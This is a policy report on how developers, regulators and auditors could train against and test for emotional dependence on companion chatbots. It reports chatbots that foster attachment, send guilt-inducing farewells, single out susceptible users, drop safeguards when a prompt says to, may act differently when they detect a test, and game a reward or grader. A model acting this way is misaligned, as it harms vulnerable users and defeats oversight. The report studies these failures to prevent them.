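Scoring one reply at a time can miss a pattern. A chatbot might never plead, yet steer the conversation back to itself whenever the user mentions a friend. A developer can catch this by having the chatbot talk to a simulated user and scoring the whole conversation.

Several recent systems do this. *EmoLLM* (2026) has the chatbot write several candidate replies at each turn, has a simulated user answer each one, and scores the results. It adds a further reward for the emotional outcome when the conversation ends. *EIBench* (2026) instead tracks the simulated user's emotional state and relationship with the chatbot throughout, and credits each reply with the change that follows it, so it is easier to tell which replies helped. *EIBench* also found that current models were good at support and building rapport but struggled to maintain boundaries when users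 pressed them, presumably to say things like "I can't live without you."

The simulated users are also becoming more realistic and take less computing to use. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators trained on logs of real people talking to language models. These simulators also estimate the user's satisfaction, so the developer doesn't need a separate grader, which cuts the computing needed for a training run by more than half.

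Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from simulated people carries over to real ones. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model trained to conduct a first psychiatric interview. The training nearly doubled its score on a clinical checklist, and the gains persisted when psychiatrists played the patients, though they may not respond as real patients would. The trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews and underestimated acute risks in 12.9% of deliberately difficult cases.

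For emotional dependence, choosing the reward is a more basic difficulty. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training with simulated users typically optimizes a single aspect of the user's state, and proposes balancing emotional needs against cognitive ones. Both approaches reward the model for leaving the simulated user in a better state at the end of the conversation. A companion may do that every night for someone who can't sleep without it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a chat, but that advantage faded over the month. Rewarding mood at the end of each conversation could therefore encourage reliance, and perhaps dependence, while every score goes up.

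### Dependence takes weeks and training scores minutes

The hardest part of training a model not to make users dependent is that dependence appears long after the replies that caused it. Developers could respond in three ways.

The easiest method is to penalize proxy behaviors, the things a chatbot does in the moment that seem likely to lead to dependence. Some of these, such as making someone feel guilty for going to bed, are wrong whether or not they cause dependence, so a developer can train against them without waiting for further evidence. Others, such as remembering yesterday's argument or saying "I'm proud of you", are objectionable only if they do lead to dependence. If a developer penalizes these and they turn out to be harmless, users lose something they value and get no protection in return.

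Developers could also simulate the whole relationship. A simulated user could return every evening for two months, with notes carried over between conversations and a made-up life that includes friends, sleep and attempts to use the chatbot less. At about 3,000 replies per relationship, simulating ten thousand relationships would take 30 million replies, which a large developer could afford.

Somebody has to decide what makes the simulated user dependent, and training will build that assumption into the chatbot. If the simulated user becomes dependent in response to warmth, training will produce a cold chatbot, but if only pleading has that effect, training will leave the warmth alone. Simulators that learn from real chat logs have the same problem, because the logs record what people typed and rarely what happened to their sleep or friendships. Long simulations are much better suited to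 checking whether a model that avoids pleading in the first week still avoids it in the eighth. This check is useful because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards have needed strengthening.

The third option is to survey users after a month or two about lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down, and whether they would make the same choices again. The answers would arrive slowly. Meta deployed eight new models in about ten months, so a model would usually have been replaced by the time its two-month survey came back.

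A developer could save time by training a second model to predict the survey answers from the first few days of conversation, but using its predictions as a reward would probably be a mistake. The predictor would rely on signs such as a user saying that they had tried to stop. A chatbot trained to lower the predicted risk could do so by helping the user stop, or by steering the conversation away from the subject, which may well be easier. The developer would do better to use the predictions only to compare versions of the chatbot, and to survey real users to check that the predictions still hold.

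If the surveys show that one version leaves more people struggling to cut down than another, the developer can look for the behavior responsible, write a constraint against it and train the model to follow it. Each round would take months. But the developer can already recognize when a chatbot pressures users not to leave, acts possessive or discourages other friendships, so the first round can start before any survey is finished.

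Providers can also address risks that build slowly while the chatbot is in use. OpenAI has developed safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize danger that becomes clear only over time. In the company's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. The summaries so far cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. Extending them to reliance would let a model respond when a user mentions for the fourth time that they couldn't stay away, though keeping any such record reduces the user's privacy.

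### A persona on someone else's model

Many companion app providers rent a model instead of training one, then write a persona and add memory and an interface. The model's developer controls what the training rewarded, while the app provider controls most of what makes the product a companion.

A limit that the developer trains into a model carries over to every app that uses the model, but limits added around the model may not. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it addressed this largely by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai. It also found that safety instructions in that prompt improved how the later Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. An app with its own system prompt wouldn't automatically get either improvement.

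Protections for minors have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra applies its stricter limits when there is a sign that the user is under 18. ChatGPT estimates its users' ages, but when another company's app rents the model, the app may have to supply that information. The model's developer also can't easily see a pattern in one user's conversations over weeks. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user's messages so that it can trace misuse to one person, but the identifiers are optional and meant for dangers such as cyberattacks.

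The persona can also weaken the limits. Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for warmth caused errors, and that instructing it to be warm caused similar but smaller and less consistent ones. Fine-tuning is the greater risk. The models fine-tuned for warmth refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on most tests of general ability, so a developer that checked only those things before allowing a customer's fine-tuned version would have missed the errors.

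Each company should be responsible for what it can fix. The model's developer should keep engagement out of the reward and train the farewell rule under many personas, including needy and possessive ones. It should also tell customers which protections are in the model and which exist only in its own app. The app provider should be responsible for the persona, memory, age checks, notifications and any fine-tuning it does. It should repeat its tests whenever the underlying model changes. By OpenAI's figures, an app that moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 might have become noticeably worse at handling emotional reliance even if its persona stayed the same.

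Anyone can download an open model's parameters and train the limits away, and the original developer can't prevent this or even learn of it. The app provider is then the only party a regulator can usefully hold responsible. The provider also has the parameters, so it can't claim that it had no control over the training.

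## Testing and auditing for emotional reliance

A regulator that holds a provider responsible for its chatbot needs evidence of what the chatbot does. An auditor can gather it from four sources: the chatbot's replies, its training process, the product in use, and the lives of its users. A company can look good on one and bad on another. For example, its chatbot might say goodbye politely in every test while its engineers reward long conversations in training, and its users might still be doing fine.

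### Four things an auditor can inspect

| Object | What it can show | What it can't show | Who can get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | How often the chatbot breaks a rule in the conversations tested | Why it does so, or what months of such replies do to someone | Anyone with an account, in all three places |
| Training process | Whether labels, reward scores or launch criteria favored engagement | Behavior that comes from the base model or a persona prompt | China: regulators, in part, through security assessments and inspections. California: people who sue. EU: authorities investigating a suspected breach of the AI Act |
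| Running product | What real users saw and did, and what the company's own experiments found | What happens after the user closes the app | China: regulators, through inspections and reported usage time. California: auditors from 2029. EU: mostly the provider itself, under the proposed KIDS Act |
| Effects on users | Whether one version leaves people worse off than another | Which replies were responsible | Nobody by right; no law explicitly requires a controlled comparison |

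A chatbot's replies are the easiest evidence to inspect, because an auditor can open an account, but the company holds nearly everything else. Chinese regulators have the broadest legal access, although the security assessment doesn't cover dependence as such. California legislators replaced the independent audits in SB 243 with self-reporting. Companies must report the number of crisis referrals, but that number is hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in danger and when the chatbot gets better at detecting danger. Until the audits under Adam's Law begin, lawsuits may reveal more, because each side has to hand over relevant internal records.

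### Tests that grade a single reply

The older test suites send a chatbot one message and grade the reply. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA* from 53 detailed personal accounts, chosen from 698 Reddit posts about ChatGPT that contained the word "companion". From these accounts they listed things people do with a companion, such as naming it or preferring it to other people. Three open language models then wrote 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviors. An AI grader, Qwen-3, rated the chatbot's reply to each message for traits that encourage companionship, such as claiming feelings, and for traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting a friend or a professional.

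Kaffee and colleagues tested four models in 2025, and all four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most when users spoke of love or intimacy, but set few boundaries when they disclosed distress. Kaffee and colleagues find this kind of pattern especially worrying because people in distress are the most vulnerable. But one of their examples is a reply that told an anxious user, "It's completely okay to not be okay right now", which many people would call good comfort.

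This problem is more severe in the user-retention category of *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulation. In the retention prompts, the user asks for friendship or emotional support, often after a bad day, and the reply fails if it tries to foster a sense of friendship. Across 14 models, all now outdated, 77% of replies failed, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. A chatbot could easily fail for keeping a lonely person company for ten minutes, as they had asked, but would pass if it recited a hotline number instead. A company that trained its chatbot to do well on this score would risk making it cold, as badly drafted limits also do.

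HumaneBench tests whether instructions can override a model's good behavior, an important question for companion apps built on other companies' models. Rumage (2025) describes its maker, Building Humane Technology, as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, the suite has 800 scenarios, including teenagers' worries about their bodies and pressure within unhealthy relationships. Fifteen models responded under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to put the user's wellbeing first, and an instruction to disregard it. ForkLog reports that the models behaved acceptably by default, but 67% began acting harmfully when a simple prompt told them to ignore people's interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably.

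Real persona prompts are rarely so blunt, but telling a model to play a codependent girlfriend pushes it in the same direction. So an auditor should test the model with the persona that users meet.

### Longer conversations with simulated users

Single-message tests miss much of what happens later in a conversation. AnthroBench, a five-turn test, looks for 14 humanlike behaviors, and for nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure and extends the conversations to as many as 12 turns, with a simulated user who pushes harder.

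In *CoMPASS*, a language model plays one of four adults, such as a 58-year-old widowed retiree who opens with small talk. As the conversation continues, the simulated user increasingly treats the chatbot as human, grows attached to it, hands over decisions to it, or does all three. In a control version, the same simulated user does none of this. Each of the eight models tested had 100 conversations, and two AI graders scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the user's attachment).

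The main grader gave two Claude models average scores of 0.14 and 0.26, two OpenAI models 0.39 and 0.40, two Gemini models 0.80 and 0.82, and two Grok models 0.82 and 0.99. Models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways, every model except the two Claude models became significantly more reinforcing than in the control conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

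*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. Its developers turned 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's behavior. For each question, they wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the whole conversation. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model avoided the harmful behavior being tested. The social column also includes subjects such as law and discrimination.

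| Model | All harmful behavior avoided | Harmful social behavior avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% | 29.4% |

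Scores were lower on emotional dependence. Twelve questions test whether a model avoids behavior such as expressing love, claiming a unique understanding of the user or undermining other relationships. On average, the ten models avoided it in only 35.0% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, passing 43 out of 72 (60%), with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way even if the conversations were independent.

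The models avoided soliciting further engagement in 1.7% of conversations, or one out of 60 (six conversations with each of ten models). Either nearly every current model does something objectionable here, or a polite "I'm here if you want to talk more" also counts as soliciting. Either way, the result doesn't help a regulator tell a better model from a worse one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also converted HumaneBench into this format, and the models they tested avoided its harmful behaviors 34.0% of the time.

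Models gave teenagers emotional support without dependence-building language 20 percentage points less often than they gave it to adults, or about six fewer conversations in 30. On the twelve behaviors that models should avoid, the difference between teenagers and adults could be due to chance.

### How far graders agree

An automated grader has to agree with people before its scores mean much. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by luck:

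κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The *ImpactBench* judge matched the majority view in 83.3% of cases where several outside experts had rated the same conversation. If guessing would have produced 50% agreement, κ is 0.333 / 0.5, or about 0.67. *DarkBench*'s three AI graders agreed with human annotators on user retention 81% to 88% of the time, with κ between 0.62 and 0.72.

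Those figures are respectable for research but weak for deciding whether a company has broken the law. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged the same 240 conversations three times, its judgments differed at least once on about 17.5% of them. The experts were no more consistent. On four HumaneBench questions, two experts judging the same conversation agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the question.

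*CoMPASS* shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Its two graders ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but one gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies and the other to only 9%. In the control conversations, where the user wasn't seeking attachment, the average scores were 0.29 and 1.21, so a legal limit of 1.0 would pass those conversations under one grader and fail them under the other. The graders also reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between a test condition and its control. They agreed relatively poorly on whether a reply offered the chatbot as a substitute for people or joined in repeated reassurance, two of the signals closest to dependence.

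Using more graders helps only a little. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the *INTIMA* measures with a panel of three graders, and all three gave different ratings in only about 1.57% of judgments, compared with the 22% expected from random guessing among three possible ratings. But language models trained on similar data can miss the same problems, so people still have to read a sample of the replies that every grader passed.

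### Whether scores predict effects on people

There is little evidence linking the chatbot behaviors that audits can measure to emotional reliance. AnthroBench's developers found in a study of 1,101 people that the behaviors they measure predict how humanlike people think a chatbot is, but a person can find a chatbot humanlike without depending on it. De Freitas and colleagues came closer by testing manipulative farewells from real apps on people, who stayed for a few extra messages. An auditor who counts those farewells is therefore measuring something with a known, though small, effect.

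In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a better score for general warmth on *INTIMA* or *CoMPASS* could mean more attachment.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that its scores come from stress tests and don't measure effects on users or how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. Its six-turn conversations also can't reproduce a relationship that lasts for months. Auditors can check whether the simulated users resemble real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a way to compare the two groups on measures such as how much emotion they express, what they reveal about their lives and what they know. Nobody seems to have shown yet that people assigned to a better-scoring model end up less dependent.

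### How many tests are enough

For a narrow rule, such as the one about farewells, an auditor can at least say how rare violations must be. Suppose the true rate of violations is p. The chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests with no violations, an auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.15% takes about 2,000 tests with no violations. If the auditor finds one violation, supporting the 1% limit takes about 470 tests in total instead of 300.

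The 1% bound assumes that the replies are independent. If an auditor collects 300 replies from 30 conversations, each reply resembles the others in its conversation. With a correlation of 0.5 between replies in the same conversation, the 300 replies carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5.5%. For a farewell rule, the auditor should therefore start 300 separate conversations.

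The tests also have to include the users most susceptible to manipulation. In the earlier example, a chatbot learned to target its 2% most susceptible users, using guilt in 86% of their farewells and 0.2% of everyone else's. If an auditor simulated only ordinary users, the chatbot would have a 55% chance of passing 300 tests without a violation. A separate set of tests simulating isolated, trusting or clingy users would expose it almost at once. The auditor should set a separate limit for each group.

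### Looking for dependent users in the logs

A provider could search its own records for users who seem dependent. But dependence is probably rare, and rare conditions defeat even accurate detectors. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment gives a rough idea of scale, although attachment isn't dependence. Suppose that 0.15% of users really are dependent, and that a detector catches 90% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. Among a million users:

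| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Of the 11,335 people the detector flags, only 1,350 (about 12%) are dependent. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to leave 99.86% of non-dependent users unflagged. No grader in the studies above comes close to that rate.

A second check on the flagged users would help if it used different evidence, such as a few questions about sleep and failed attempts to cut down. If this check were as accurate as the detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, about 92% of the people flagged by both would be dependent. Running another language model over the same chats wouldn't achieve this, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

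The total number of flags is also a poor guide to whether a product is getting worse. If dependence doubled to 0.30%, the share of users flagged would rise only from 1.13% to 1.27%. A change in slang could produce the same increase by causing slightly more false positives.

### Objections to auditing

Companies will train on any test they can see. Kran and colleagues even recommend fine-tuning models against *DarkBench*. This is a fairly small problem for a farewell rule, because an auditor can keep writing new goodbyes, and a chatbot that lets people leave however they phrase it has learned the rule. Training against the auditor's grader is more dangerous, because the chatbot learns to do whatever the grader overlooks. A regulator should therefore publish the rule and several hundred human-labeled replies, but keep the test conversations and the grader secret. It can then calibrate each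 new grader on the labeled replies, so that a 1% limit means roughly the same thing every year.

A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule this out, and they add that some bad behavior might be a response to being tested. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model suspected a simulated user, but a model may suspect one without mentioning it. The best check is to compare test results with real conversations. If the hidden tests find no pleading in 2,000 farewells, but a random sample of 2,000 farewells from the company's logs contains 40 pleas, the tests have failed, either because the model recognized them or because the simulated users were unrealistic.

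Auditing real use for emotional reliance requires access to conversations that people believed were private. The auditor can avoid reading most of them by running an automated grader on the company's servers and taking away only the counts. A dishonest company could leave out the worst logs. To catch this, the auditor can secretly hold a few hundred conversations through ordinary accounts, keep copies, and check that the company's count includes them. People still have to read some real chats to find what the grader misses, and those chats should come from users who agreed. The users most attached to a companion may be the least willing, so this sample may not be representative.

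Self-reporting avoids the privacy problem, but the results depend on what the company chooses to count. A company can define "goodbye" narrowly, choose a lenient grader or test only its mildest character. It may do this in good faith, since a company that can't test for slow harm will report what it can measure. Self-reports become much more useful when an outsider can repeat the calculation and the company faces a penalty for errors.

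### What gambling laboratories certify

Laboratories approved by the Gambling Commission test new online slot games in Britain. They examine the random number generator, the rules and the average share of stakes that the game returns to players. After release, the operator compares the return on real spins with the intended figure. If payouts on a £1 spin have a standard deviation of £10, a million spins are enough to estimate the average return to within about 2p. A significant change to the game requires another test.

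Slot machines are much easier to certify than chatbots. The designers can calculate the correct return from the list of prizes and their odds, and the next spin doesn't depend on who is playing or what they did before. The game also stays the same after the test, whereas a companion chatbot's behavior can change when the provider edits the system prompt, adds a memory feature or moves to a new model. A certificate should therefore apply to an exact combination of model, persona and memory settings, and expire when any of them changes substantially.

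When a laboratory approves a slot machine, it certifies that the game is fair and follows the technical rules, but people can still lose their savings on it. A laboratory could likewise certify that a companion chatbot lets users leave. A provider would mislead people if it advertised that certificate as proof that its chatbot doesn't cause dependence.

### The strongest feasible audit

A better audit would combine a review of the company's documents, hidden tests of the chatbot, and a randomized comparison of how users fare.

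The document review should cover the reward model's training labels, the instructions given to graders, the persona prompts and the criteria for launching new versions. Auditors should ask for every experiment that changed session length or the share of users who return, including those the company abandoned. They should also run the reward model themselves, for example on 500 goodbyes, each with a plain reply and a guilt-inducing one, to see which kind of reply scores higher. Even an average lead of one point for the guilt-inducing replies would be serious, as in the earlier goodnight example. This test works even if the company never wrote down that it wanted longer conversations. If the app's company rents its model, auditors will also need the model developer's cooperation.

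For the hidden tests, auditors should use the real app through ordinary paid accounts, with its memory and personas switched on. Some simulated users should return every evening for weeks. For each group of users, including the isolated and the very young, 2,000 separate conversations that end in a farewell would support a limit of 0.15%. At least two graders from different companies should score the conversations, and people should read a random sample of those that pass. Auditors should also include users who are grieving or frightened, and fail a chatbot that brushes them off, because otherwise a company could pass by making its companion cold.

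The last part is a holdout, a random group of users whom the provider keeps on a different version for comparison. Companies already do this for a week at a time to measure engagement. Here, the holdout group would get a version without the suspect features, such as unprompted messages or claims to miss the user. After three to six months, both groups would answer questions about sleep, time with friends, failed attempts to cut down on use, and whether they would choose to repeat those months. An independent body should choose the questions and analyze the answers, and the regulator should decide in advance how large a difference between the groups is acceptable.

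This design exposes nobody to a version the company wasn't already offering. It would still be unkind to make someone's companion suddenly distant, so the provider should assign people to a version when they sign up. The trial then doesn't measure the effects on users who have been attached for years. It also can't show whether either version is better than no chatbot.

The necessary size depends on what the auditor wants to detect. These are the numbers of completed surveys needed in each group for an 80% chance of finding a real difference:

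| Difference between versions | Surveys per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations on a wellbeing scale | About 1,600 |
| 0.05 standard deviations on a wellbeing scale | About 6,300 |
| Dependence in 0.30% of users instead of 0.15% | About 15,700 |

If one person in five answers, the last of these would require inviting more than 150,000 people. Only a large provider could do that, so a regulator could require the full trial only from providers with more than, say, a million monthly users, and ask smaller ones to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The analysis should also examine people with few friends separately, since they may be most at risk. People who quit the app must get the survey too, since they may have left because it was hurting them.

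No current law requires all of this. Chinese regulators could come closest to carrying out the document review under their existing powers. California could write hidden tests into the rules for its 2029 audits. The monitoring duty in the EU's KIDS Act could include a holdout, with parents' consent for children, if the final text or later guidance says so.

The hidden tests, user surveys and document review will sometimes give conflicting results. If the chatbot passes the hidden tests but a larger share of its users struggle to stop than in the holdout group, the rules are incomplete, and the regulator should have the company switch off the suspect features one at a time. If the documents reveal an engagement reward but the tests and surveys find nothing wrong, the company should still remove the reward, because otherwise the next version will be trained on it again.
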